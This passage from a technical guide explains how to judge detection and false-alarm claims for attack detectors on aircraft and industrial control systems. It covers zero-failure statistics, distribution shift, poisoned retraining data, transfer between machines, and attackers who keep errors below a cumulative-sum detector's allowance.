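If a detector catches each attack with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all n attacks is dⁿ. The lowest detection rate that a perfect score supports with 95% confidence is the one at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance:

dⁿ = 0.05, so d = 0.05^(1/n)

The *AnoMili* tests used ten attack scenarios. For ten attacks, d is 0.741, which means a detector that catches only 74% of such attacks would still catch all ten in one test out of 20. Catching all ten therefore supports a detection rate above 74%.

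Solving the same equation for n gives the number of attacks needed, a formula that Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply to software that estimates shoppers' ages:

n = ln 0.05 / ln d

For a detection rate of 99%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so a team needs 299 detections without a miss. For 99.9%, it needs 2,995.

Misses lower the bound considerably in small tests. Joshi (2023), in *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments*, calculated these lower bounds at 95% confidence:

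| Attacks tested | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 78.4% | 71.7% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 90.9% | 87.9% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 95.3% | 93.8% |

A reported detection rate of 93% could mean that the detector caught 14 of 15 attacks or 93 of 100. The first result supports a true rate above 72%, and the second supports one above 87%.

The attacks may not be independent either. If ten scripts produce 30 attacks each, and the detector's success depends only on the script, the test has ten trials and a perfect score again supports a detection rate of only 74%. For less extreme cases, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, because it is an approximation based on variance, not a count of trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets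 the detection probability vary between clusters. Kaur also points out that a hundred attempts by one tester count as a single trial if the tester adjusts each attempt in light of the last.

### Picking the best of many versions

These bounds assume that a team tests one finished detector once. Suppose the team instead tests 20 versions on the same ten attacks and reports the best result. If every version has a true detection rate of 74%, each has a 5% chance of detecting all ten. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one detects all ten is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

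Versions of one detector tend to miss the same attacks, so the real chance is usually lower. Dividing the 5% by the number of versions gives a bound that is valid however similar they are:

d = (0.05 / 20)^(1/10) ≈ 0.55

Even a perfect score by the best of 20 versions would support only a detection rate above 55%. To support 99%, that version would have to catch 597 attacks without a miss, about twice as many as if only one version had been tested.

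Readers can make this correction only if they know how many versions the team tried. Often there is no clear number, because a team looks at the test results, changes a feature, and looks again. Baygin and colleagues call this test-set erosion and advise getting a new test set when it happens.

They also give a constructed example of how misleading the result can be, with 60 randomly labelled samples and 10,000 features that are pure noise. Cross-validated accuracy is 93.3% if researchers first choose the features using all the labels, but 51.7% if they choose them afresh within each training set. From the first result, 56 correct out of 60, the exact formula would put accuracy above 85%, although no program could do better than guessing on these data.

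Adjusting only the threshold does less damage. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues do this deliberately with an age-estimation program. After the test, they set the age limit just above the highest age the program estimated for any under-age person, so that it catches all of them. They warn that choosing the threshold afterwards could make the reliability claim optimistic. The 74% bound for ten attacks still holds, though, if the attacks are a random sample and the team changes nothing else. But any detector can catch all ten at a low enough threshold, so the team also has to measure false alarms at that threshold on new normal flights.

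### Counting alarm-free hours

Suppose a detector raises false alarms at random, at an average rate of λ per flight hour. The chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = −ln 0.05 / T ≈ 3 / T

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to remind surgeons that if none of n patients has had a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n.

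A detector that raises no false alarms in 100 flight hours supports only a claim that its false alarm rate is below 0.03 per hour, or one every 33 hours. Ten alarm-free minutes of bus traffic support only a rate below 18 per hour. To show that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a team needs about 3,000 hours of recording with no false alarms, 4,740 hours with one, or 6,300 hours with two.

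Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't strengthen the evidence. At one decision per second, 100 hours contain 360,000 decisions, and the rule of three gives a false-positive rate below 0.0008% per decision. At 3,600 decisions per hour, the upper limit is again 0.03 false alarms per hour.

Ten aircraft each flying ten hours a day would log 3,000 hours in a month, so this test is practical. But if false alarms depend on the weather or on a worn sensor, hours from the same storm or the same aircraft are correlated, much like windows from the same attack, so the hours should come from many flights and several aircraft.

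### Failure rates too low to test

Halving the acceptable rate doubles the required hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for flight-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission corresponds to one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

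Butler and Finelli call failure rates below one in 10 million hours "ultrareliable". A detector that automatically disconnects a sensor might need to be that reliable, but one that only writes to a maintenance log doesn't need to be nearly as reliable. To show that false alarms were that rare, a team would need 30 million alarm-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take ten years to fly that many, and the engineers couldn't change the detector in the meantime.

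Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks will both miss only 0.25% if their misses are independent. Butler and Finelli reject assuming such independence for software. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Two detectors could likewise both miss a slow sensor drift. To confirm the 0.25% directly, a team would need about 1,200 attacks without a joint miss.

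### What other evidence can add

Engineers can prove some properties by analysis, such as the longest time a detector takes to reach a decision. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof and reliability analysis are practical only if engineers design the system for them, for instance by limiting the number of interacting components. A detector with a receive-only connection to the data bus can't send false commands, however badly its software fails. If it also has no authority over sensors or controls, its false alarms only take up attention, and 3,000 hours may be enough. These measures limit the harm from a bad detector, but they don't show that it catches attacks.

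Evidence from design and verification can also reduce the amount of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, let an assessor state a partial belief and then calculate with the least favourable assumptions consistent with it. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident, before any flights, that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours. By their formula, about 1,730 alarm-free hours would then give 95% confidence in a rate below one per 1,000 hours, compared with 3,000 from testing alone. If the assessor started at 50%, it would take about 3,270 hours, so weak prior evidence gains nothing here. (The two kinds of confidence also differ in meaning, since only the assessor's is a probability that the claim is true.)

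The proportional saving is similar at lower rates. With 80% prior confidence in a rate ten times better than the target, the 30 million hours would fall to about 17 million, still far beyond any test programme. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. The 80% also needs a justification, such as the record of similar systems, but a new type of detector has little record.

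Monitoring the detector in airline service can supply many more hours. An airline can have the detector write only to a log at first, then allow cockpit alerts once the log supports a low enough false-alarm rate. If 100 aircraft fly 3,000 hours each in a year without a false alarm, the rate is below one per 100,000 hours. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to keep such records for a safety monitor on a self-driving car. They show that if the logs record failures without separating false alarms from misses, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can make dangerously optimistic claims.

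Evidence from past operation loses much of its value when operating conditions change. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in one setting replace only about 120 in another, even though the second setting has fewer adverse scenarios.

### Normal flights and future attacks

Service records are much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. Every alarm appears in the log, and engineers can investigate it. A missed attack triggers no alarm, so it is recorded only if someone discovers it another way. Attacks are also so rare that years of service might not include one.

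Engineers can choose an aircraft type, a set of routes, a season and a software version, then count the false alarms on normal flights picked at random. This gives them an estimate of the false-alarm rate under those conditions, with a valid bound. They can't sample future attacks this way, because most don't exist yet and attackers may choose them after learning how the detector works.

A bound on the detection rate therefore holds only for the population from which the testers drew their attacks. If they drew 299 attacks from a catalogue of message floods and large false readings, and the detector caught them all, it probably catches over 99% of that catalogue. It could still miss every slow drift, even if it caught another 10,000 attacks from the same catalogue. The bound on the weighted detection rate likewise applies to the testers' mix of attack families, not an attacker's. More generally,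 Kaur points out that a test with no failures on one distribution doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless some assumption links the two.

Testers can instead define a range of physical effects and sample from it. For example, they could specify false altitudes that drift at 0.1 to 50 feet per second and begin at any point in the flight, then draw 299 of them at random. If the detector catches them all in time, the 99% bound applies to the average detection rate across that range. The 1% that the detector may still miss could consist entirely of the slowest drifts, so testers also need a separate sample of those, with its own bound.

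## Checking whether the figure survives changed conditions

Even 3,000 alarm-free hours support a claim only about flights like those recorded. Winter weather, a replacement sensor or a different aircraft can produce data unlike any that engineers used to build the detector. This difference between development data and data in use is called a distribution shift.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes two basic kinds. In a label shift, the mix of attack and normal samples changes, but each kind looks the same as before. In a covariate shift, the readings themselves change. Label shift is easy to correct for with Bayes' rule, as long as the detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same. Other changes alter those two rates, and then only new measurements help:

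| What changes | Example | Rate that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | A worn sensor, colder air | False-positive rate, and often the detection rate |
| The attacks | A new way to falsify a reading | Detection rate |
| The machine | A second aircraft of the same type | Both |

### What changes after the test

Pilots and weather cause much of the variation between flights. *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID* (2022) warns that a pilot's actions can alter the readings of every sensor, so an anomaly detector may flag many sections of any flight. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (2026) uses over 28,000 Cessna 172 flights from the same source, across different seasons, weather and missions. In these data, the normal range of an engine reading depends on conditions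 such as airspeed, altitude and outside temperature, so a fixed limit doesn't work well.

A change in flight phase alone can make a detector useless. *Unsupervised Transfer Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) simulated aircraft engines in five phases, from take-off to landing. When the training data for one aircraft came only from high-altitude cruise, most of the resulting models flagged every normal sample from the other phases.

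Signals also change as equipment wears out and mechanics replace it. A degrading sensor mounting lets through more vibration, and even a healthy replacement transmitter has an electrical signature unfamiliar to a detector that reads voltages. *Pneuma* (2026), a benchmark built from commercial aircraft data, leaves out the 500 flights before each event and the 50 after it, because early wear or the settling-in after maintenance could contaminate the data. But a detector in service has to work on those flights too, and at four flights a day they would cover about four and a half months per event.

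A software update can change the numbers without any physical change. If an update makes one module report temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, a reading of 15°C is treated as 15°F, or about −9°C.

Routes matter because of satellite-navigation jamming, which drowns out the signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identifies hotspots for both. A detector built from flights that avoid these areas may raise alarms throughout a jammed flight even though nobody has touched the aircraft's data buses. Whether those alarms are false depends on what the detector is supposed to catch, so researchers have to decide how to label jammed flights before the test. They may not always know which flights were jammed, since GAO found that the US Federal Aviation Administration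 had no defined way to monitor all such threats in real time.

Attacks also change, and the usual test for this is to leave one family of attacks out of training and check whether the detector catches it. *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) gives an extreme example from a car. A detector trained on false engine-speed messages caught 99.9% of such messages but none of the false gear messages. When trained on false gear messages instead, it caught 99.8% of those and 0.1% of the false engine-speed messages.

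### How a threshold drifts

Suppose a detector's scores on normal flights follow a normal distribution. Engineers set the threshold at the 99th percentile, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so 1% of seconds in normal flight raise an alarm. If winter raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9% of those seconds raise an alarm. A shift of two standard deviations increases the false alarm rate to 37%.

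A stricter threshold is more sensitive to the same shift. To get one false alarm per 1,000 hours at one independent decision per second, the threshold has to be about five standard deviations above the mean. Counting every flagged second, the two thresholds give:

| Shift in normal scores | Threshold set for 1% | Threshold set for one false alarm per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 per hour | 1 per 1,000 hours |
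| One standard deviation | 333 per hour | 1 per 9 hours |
| Two standard deviations | 1,340 per hour | 5 per hour |

A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the first rate by nine and the second by more than 100. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve this far from the mean, so the actual factors will differ. But a detector that met a strict target in summer may still miss it by a wide margin in winter.

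Scores can also fall, for example if engineers calibrated the detector in turbulence and the aircraft then flies in calm air. False alarms almost disappear, so the change may go unnoticed, but attacks become harder to detect. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, an attack that adds three standard deviations to the score raises an alarm in 75% of seconds. If scores then fall by one standard deviation, the same attack raises an alarm in 37% of seconds.

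Detectors that accumulate evidence can turn a small lasting shift into repeated alarms. Akowuah and Kong (2021), in *Real-Time Adaptive Sensor Attack Detection in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a running sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − λ)

Here r(t) is the residual and λ is an allowance subtracted at each step. The detector raises an alarm when the sum S(t) exceeds a threshold, then resets it to zero. If residuals average 1.5 feet and λ is 2 feet, the sum keeps falling back towards zero. If a worn altimeter raises the average to 2.5 feet, the sum grows by about half a foot per step. With one step per second and a threshold of 30 feet, the detector then raises a false alarm about once a minute until someone replaces the altimeter.

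### What a calibrated false-alarm rate assumes

Some detectors come with a mathematical guarantee on false alarms. Conformal methods, for example, compare each new score with n scores from normal data that engineers set aside for calibration. They calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is at most, say, 1%. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 1%, whatever the shape of the distribution.

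The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new normal score to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration scores, the detector raises an alarm only if the new score is higher than all of them. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, each has the same chance of being the highest, so the new one is the highest at most 1% of the time.

Flight data violate this assumption in at least two ways. Readings from neighbouring seconds are similar, so a gust that causes one high score usually causes several. Conditions also change over time. If cold air raises the residuals, for example, the highest score is more likely to come from January than from July. An ordinary threshold at the 99th percentile has the same problem, because it also assumes that future normal scores will resemble past ones.

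Researchers can accidentally hide the problem by shuffling the seconds of data from all their flights and randomly dividing them into calibration and test sets. This makes the two sets exchangeable, so the measured false-positive rate will come out close to 1%. That rate may not hold for next month's flights, which weren't part of the shuffle.

Calibrating on whole flights, using each flight's highest score, is better because flights drawn at random from the same fleet and season are much closer to exchangeable than individual seconds are. Engineers would need at least 499 calibration flights to guarantee a false alarm on at most one two-hour flight in 500, or about one per 1,000 hours. The guarantee would apply only to that fleet and season.

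Engineers can also remove some of the variation before setting a threshold. *Anomaly Detection Based on Confidence Intervals Using SOM* (2015) groups aircraft-engine data by environmental conditions and corrects the engine measurements for those conditions before looking for anomalies. But if each group needs its own threshold, it needs its own data. Dividing 3,000 alarm-free hours equally among 20 combinations of season and flight phase leaves 150 hours for each, which is only enough to support a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 50 hours.

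### A 1% threshold that flagged 80% of normal data

In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift for five published detectors on the SWaT, WADI and HAI industrial datasets. Four of them (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF) use neural networks to predict or reconstruct sensor readings. The fifth, GeCo, automatically derives a model of the process from normal operation.

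To compare them, the researchers took each detector's stored residuals and calculated a "residual energy":

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r lists the residuals at one moment, μ is their average in normal training data, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. μ and Σ define what counts as normal. With a single sensor, the energy is half the square of the residual's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, so a residual three standard deviations away has an energy of 4.5.

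They then set a threshold at the 99th percentile of the energy in the normal training data, which should have flagged about 1% of the normal samples in the later SWaT recording. The four neural detectors flagged 78% to 80% of them, and GeCo flagged 1.3%. The four neural detectors also flagged 93% to 95% of attack samples, which would look excellent in a paper that reported only the detection rate.

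These false-positive rates are for alarms based on the energy, not on the scores that each detector normally computes from its residuals. The researchers replaced those scores with the energy to find out where detection goes wrong, but the energy may be more sensitive to drift. On HAI, with thresholds meant to flag 0.5% of normal data, GDN's usual kind of score flagged 0.51% and the energy flagged 2.19%. The energy still ranked attacks above normal samples better, so a higher AUC doesn't mean that a threshold will keep its intended false-alarm rate.

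The SWaT result shows that the residuals of four detectors changed greatly between two recordings of the same plant. GDN's normal energy rose to about 10,000 times its expected level during the later recording. Shi and colleagues did not identify a physical cause. GeCo's figure on the same recording was low, so the size of the drift depends on the detector as well as the plant.

### Updating what counts as normal

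The obvious remedy is to update the reference with recent data. Shi and colleagues recalculated μ and Σ every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. In a guarded version, they skipped the update if more than 20% of the previous hour's samples had unusually high energy, but never for more than 24 updates in a row. The alarm threshold also followed recent data. On SWaT, the guarded version gave mixed results:

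| Detector | Attack / normal samples flagged, fixed reference | Attack / normal samples flagged, updated reference | AUC, fixed to updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3% / 79.6% | 35.1% / 1.3% | 0.814 to 0.802 |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6% / 79.2% | 71.2% / 1.4% | 0.848 to 0.920 |
| TranAD | 93.4% / 78.3% | 7.1% / 2.1% | 0.428 to 0.391 |
| NSIBF | 94.1% / 80.3% | 40.2% / 4.7% | 0.836 to 0.834 |
| GeCo | 68.8% / 1.3% | 5.2% / 1.2% | 0.887 to 0.518 |

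Updating lowered the four high false-positive rates to between 1% and 5%, but it left GeCo, which hadn't needed updating, barely able to distinguish attacks from normal data. GeCo's AUC after the update was 0.518, which is close to chance.

The ten-hour attack in SWaT shows how this can happen. By its end, the attack fills nine of the window's 12 hours, so the reference describes the attack as normal. The guard doesn't always prevent this. It raised FuSAGNet's AUC from 0.709 to 0.920 but made no difference to TranAD or GeCo. The ten-hour attack also strongly affects every score in the table because it accounts for most of SWaT's attack samples.

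On WADI, updating raised the AUC of three detectors from 0.45–0.58 to 0.77–0.79. On HAI, where normal behaviour had hardly drifted, it slightly reduced the AUC of all five detectors. Updating therefore makes sense only when there is evidence of drift. Updating only the detectors whose typical hourly energy was far above its expected level gave a mean AUC of 0.809 over all 15 combinations of detector and dataset, compared with 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with updates for every detector.

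That rule used the whole recording to decide whether to update, but a detector in flight has only the data recorded so far. The rule also worked poorly on short runs of a chemical plant. Of the 17 recordings it selected for updating, updating improved the results on only five and worsened them on eight.

Moving only the threshold, without updating the reference, is sometimes enough. For NSIBF on SWaT, this cut the share of normal samples flagged from 80.3% to 3.3%, and the detector still caught 71.1% of attack samples. Both results are better than those from updating the reference. The same change worked badly for GDN, which then caught 16.4% of attack samples and flagged 10.4% of normal ones.

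Retraining a detector on recent data carries the same risk as updating its reference, because an undetected attack can end up in the "normal" training set. So can flights with unrecorded jamming. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tested how much damage this does to 11 detectors on SWaT. The researchers added attack samples equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal training data, but kept the validation and test data free of such tampering. Four of the five detectors that were best on clean data lost about half their F1 or more when the researchers added just 1%, picked at random:

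| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, 1% attack samples added |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (reconstructs short sequences) | 0.881 | 0.440 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.876 | 0.398 |
| Angle-based detector | 0.874 | 0.305 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.848 | 0.335 |

The scores of some simpler methods hardly changed. Principal component analysis fell by at most 0.045 from a clean F1 of 0.813, and an isolation forest did not fall from its clean F1 of 0.733. A team that chose its detector by clean F1 would therefore have picked one of those whose scores dropped most.

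The steepest falls may partly reflect the design of the test. For most detectors, a random split put samples from the same attacks in both the training and test data. A method that compares each sample with its nearest neighbours could then match a test attack to a near-copy among its "normal" examples. In practice, the retraining data would more likely include one whole attack, and the detector might still catch attacks that looked different.

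A paper that calls its detector "adaptive" should explain what adapts. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes blind adaptation, which updates the model on a schedule, from informed adaptation, which updates it only after a sign of change. The hourly update is blind, and its guarded version is partly informed. Akowuah and Kong's detector is adaptive in a different sense. It changes λ according to how soon an attack could cause harm, allowing more false alarms when time is short. It doesn't relearn what counts as normal, so it needs the same tests for drift as a fixed detector.

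Adaptation also makes earlier test results weaker evidence. If a detector updates itself every hour, 3,000 alarm-free hours were logged by thousands of slightly different versions, and the next version may behave differently.

### Moving a detector to another machine

Two aircraft of the same type can differ enough to affect a detector's performance. In the engine simulation described earlier, the second aircraft followed a different flight profile, and its fan, compressors and turbines had 98% of the first one's capacity and efficiency. When data from the second aircraft were scarce, data from the first could improve its detector, but the differences between the two limited the improvement. *TARD* (2025) notes that most methods for sharing detectors across a fleet assume that its machines behave alike, although their behavior varies with environment and operation.

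Joshi and colleagues trained a small neural network on the SWaT treatment plant, then ran it on the WADI distribution network without retraining. They report a successful transfer, with F1 falling only from 0.981 to 0.957, but the error rates rose more sharply. On SWaT, the model missed 0.8% of anomalies and falsely flagged 2.1% of normal samples. The precision and recall reported for WADI imply that it missed 6% and falsely flagged about 3.7%, or about 130 seconds per hour of normal operation.

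The labels in this transfer came from three hand-written rules, not from the recorded attacks, so the result doesn't show that a detector of real attacks keeps its detection rate in a new plant. A running pump should change a tank's level in either plant, so a network that has learned this rule can plausibly apply it in both. An aircraft detector could use such relations too, since altitude and vertical speed should agree on every aircraft. The transfer is hard to check because the paper lists the network's ten SWaT inputs but not the WADI signals that replaced them.

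Cars provide better evidence because researchers have carried out the same attacks on several models. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, tested five detection methods on seven datasets from the Controller Area Network (CAN), the usual data bus in cars. One dataset contains identical attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. A method that learns which vehicle states normally occur together had an F1 score of 89% on the Renault and 30% on the Opel. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal samples left unflagged. The method's balanced accuracy was 90% on the Renault and 50% on the Opel, which is no better than guessing.

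Koltai and colleagues appear to have trained each method afresh on each car's normal traffic. The gap therefore shows that a method can fail on a second car even after learning that car's normal behaviour. Moving an already trained detector to another car would usually be harder. The researchers deliberately did little tuning for each dataset, so an engineer who adjusted the method to the Opel might get better results.

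In *can-train-and-test*, Lampe and Meng (2023) tested trained detectors on cars missing from the training data. Averaged over their models, F1 was 0.498 on familiar cars with known attacks, 0.458 on familiar cars with new attacks, and 0.421 on unfamiliar cars with known attacks. They suggest that a new vehicle may disrupt a detector more than a new attack does.

The averages are too unreliable to support that conclusion. The reported F1 seems to describe attacks alone for some models and to be a weighted average over normal and attack samples for others. On the unfamiliar cars, the best model was a clustering method called BIRCH, with an F1 of 0.962, accuracy and recall of 97.45%, and precision of 94.97%. Another model's results imply that 2.55% of those samples were attacks. If so, a detector that never raised an alarm would get exactly BIRCH's figures under the weighted average.

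The effect is clearer in individual models. In the same part of the data, a nearest-neighbour classifier had an F1 of 0.325 on familiar cars and attacks. Its F1 fell to 0.0002 on unfamiliar cars with the same attacks and to 0.001 on familiar cars with new attacks, so either change alone made it useless.

### Tests to ask for

For all of these tests, engineers need to freeze the detector, including its threshold, before they collect the new data. They should then count false alarms on normal flights and repeat the same attacks under the new conditions, because the change can cause more false alarms, hide attacks, or both.

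| Test | How to run it | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Later flights | Record weeks or months after the last training flight | Ageing sensors and gradual drift |
| Another aircraft | Use one of the same type that played no part in training or setting the threshold | Differences between units and installations |
| Another season | Fly similar routes in summer and winter | Effects of temperature and weather |
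| After a software update | Repeat the same flight profiles before and after the update | Changed units, timing or message contents |

Zaro's split of office traffic by time was a mild version of testing on later flights. Splitting one afternoon's data from a laboratory rig into earlier and later halves would be an even milder test, because the equipment and surroundings hardly change.

Researchers should report results for each condition separately. If a detector raises no false alarms in 900 summer hours and 90 in 100 winter hours, it averages 0.09 per hour overall but 0.9 in winter. Likewise, the 3,000 alarm-free hours supporting a claim about winter must all be flown in winter.

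If the detector updates itself, the team should leave the updates on and run an attack that lasts longer than the window of recent data it learns from. If that window is 12 hours, the attack should be a slow drift in a reading over more than 12 hours of operation, spread over several flights if the detector keeps its data between them. The team can run a frozen copy of the original detector alongside it. If the copy keeps raising alarms after the updated detector stops, the updated detector may have learned to treat the attack as normal.

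## Testing against informed attackers and attacks published later

An attacker would try such a slow drift only after learning that the detector updates itself. Most test sets use attacks designed without that knowledge. Researchers record them once, often before the detector exists, and then score every detector on the same recordings.

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when two altitude readings differ by more than 60 feet, and the test set contains 50 false altitudes with errors of 100 to 1,000 feet. The detector catches all 50. An attacker who knows the threshold can choose an error of 50 feet, which the detector will never catch. The detector still helps, because the attacker has to use an error of 50 feet instead of 1,000. How much it helps depends on the harm a 50-foot error can do, which the 100% detection rate does not measure.

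### Assuming the attacker knows the detector

A detector has to stay effective for 20 years or more with few updates, and attackers can buy used avionics from parts dealers and study them on a bench. Wool and Gilboa Markevich allow for such study by assuming that their attacker may already know the target system's hardware and layout. They also warn that an attacker who knows about a detector that reads message content may send data very close to normal.

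Some test sets include subtle attacks. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) studies the radio broadcasts in which aircraft report their positions. It leaves out jamming and deleted messages, partly because they are easy to notice, and concentrates on false and altered messages, including "gradual" attacks that change a reported value slightly and continuously. But a gradual attack is still a fixed attack if researchers choose its slope without considering the detector.

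The "stealthy" benchmark that Kreso and colleagues use is a slow manipulation of a water level in the SWaT water plant. Earlier papers had already used this recording, so nobody designed this attack to evade the new detector either. The alarm after 43.5 seconds shows that the detector can catch a slow attack, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an informed attacker. Testing with altered copies of known attacks comes closer to simulating an informed attacker, provided that the search for alterations uses the detector under test.

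### What a cumulative sum misses

For simple detectors, algebra can replace the search. The running sum described earlier is a cumulative-sum detector, often shortened to CUSUM. With b for the allowance and τ for the alarm threshold, its formula is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − b)

The sum starts at zero. If the first residual is no larger than b, then |r(1)| − b is zero or negative, so S(1) is also zero. The same is true at every later step, so a bias that keeps the residual at or below b never raises an alarm, no matter how long it lasts or how low the threshold is.

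An attacker can also exceed b for a while. Each step changes the sum by at least |r(t)| − b, so if there has been no alarm after T steps,

|r(1)| + |r(2)| + … + |r(T)| ≤ τ + bT

The threshold appears once in this limit and the allowance appears T times. In a long attack, b matters far more than τ.

Suppose an aircraft works out its height by adding up its vertical speed, with no absolute height reference such as a barometric altimeter. A cumulative-sum detector checks the vertical speed once a second with an allowance of 0.1 m/s. A constant error of 0.1 m/s raises no alarm, and after 30 minutes the height is wrong by

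0.1 m/s × 1,800 s = 180 m

That is about 590 feet, more than half of the 1,000 feet that normally separate aircraft vertically.

If the detector also compared the calculated height with the altimeter reading and allowed a difference of up to 15 metres, it would raise an alarm after 150 seconds, unless the attacker falsified the altimeter reading too.

Engineers can't set the allowance b close to zero. If normal residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.08 m/s. If b were smaller than that, the sum would climb on every normal flight. An attacker who controls the whole reading can hold the residual at exactly 0.1 m/s, but noise limits an attacker who can only add a constant error to the reading. At an error of about 0.07 m/s, the average size of the residual already equals b, and any larger error makes the sum climb until it triggers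 an alarm.

Averaging readings can reveal an attack smaller than the noise if the error lasts. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth, so a constant error of half the original standard deviation equals five standard deviations of the average. Kreso and colleagues report a detection rate of 50.5% on the WADI water network, compared with 76.6% on SWaT. They partly blame the three WADI attacks that are smaller than the noise, and say that such attacks limit any unsupervised detector. That claim is too strong for lasting errors, but more convincing for short attacks or errors that change sign and cancel out.

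A cumulative-sum detector can use this by keeping two sums, one that grows with positive residuals and one that grows with negative ones. Random noise then mostly cancels, so the allowance can be much smaller.

### Measuring the harm that remains

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed a measure for comparing such designs. They assume that the attacker knows the physical model, the detector and its threshold, and stays just short of triggering an alarm. For each detector setting, they plot the largest deviation this attacker can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A lower curve means that an undetected attacker can cause less deviation at the same rate of false alarms.

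Here is a version of the measure for three invented detectors that check vertical speed once a second. Normal residuals are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the attack doesn't affect the detector's predictions. The figures are the largest height errors that an attacker could build up in 30 minutes without an alarm:

| Detector | One false alarm per hour | One per 100 hours | One per 1,000 hours |
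|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any single large residual | 650 m | 840 m | 920 m |
| One sum of absolute residuals, b = 0.1 m/s | 181 m | 181 m | 181 m |
| Separate positive and negative sums, b = 0.02 m/s | 37 m | 39 m | 39 m |

The single-residual detector needs a threshold of about 0.51 m/s to limit false alarms to one per 1,000 hours, and an attacker can stay just below that threshold every second. For the other two detectors, almost all the error comes from the allowance, and raising τ to reduce false alarms adds only a metre or two.

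A fixed attack set could hide these differences. If researchers tested the detectors on 100 attacks that each added 1 m/s to the vertical speed, all three would catch nearly every attack within a few seconds. Each paper could then report a detection rate of about 100% with one false alarm per 1,000 hours, even though an informed attacker could cause more than 20 times as much height error with the first detector as with the third.

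If a healthy sensor reads 0.03 m/s too high, the third detector's positive sum climbs during normal flight and raises a false alarm every few minutes, whereas the second detector would tolerate this error. Engineers therefore have to measure the time between false alarms on real flights with several sensors, because a calculation that assumes ideal noise, like the one behind the table, will overestimate it.

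Urbina and colleagues found that many published detection schemes did not limit the effect of stealthy attacks, though in several cases a suitable combination of detectors and settings did. Their measure gives a defender a limit on the harm even when the detector misses the attack.

However, it needs a physical model and a definition of harm. A detector that checks message order or a program's memory use has no natural scale in metres. A false engine-fire warning is either on or off, so there is no gradual deviation to plot. Even for height, a deviation of 39 metres matters little in cruise but a great deal just before landing, so a team has to set a separate limit for each phase of flight.

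The worst case is harder to find for a neural network than for a sum, so a team usually has to search for it, and a poor search will make the detector look safer than it is. The limit applies only to the readings the attacker is assumed to control. If the detector compares two sensors and the attacker can falsify both consistently, the residual can stay at zero while the error grows.

### What the fingerprinting test covered

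Where this measure doesn't apply, evaluators can check a detector against attacks published after the detector was. Its developers cannot have tuned it on those attacks, which is also the reason for keeping a sealed attack set. Such attacks are few, though, and researchers tend to publish the ones that are new and successful, so the share a detector catches is not an estimate of its detection rate on future attacks.

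Wool and Gilboa Markevich's voltage detector, which fingerprints ARINC 429 transmitters, is a good candidate for this kind of check. They designed it for "technician attacks", in which someone with brief physical access replaces or adds a unit, and assumed the attacker would use off-the-shelf hardware.

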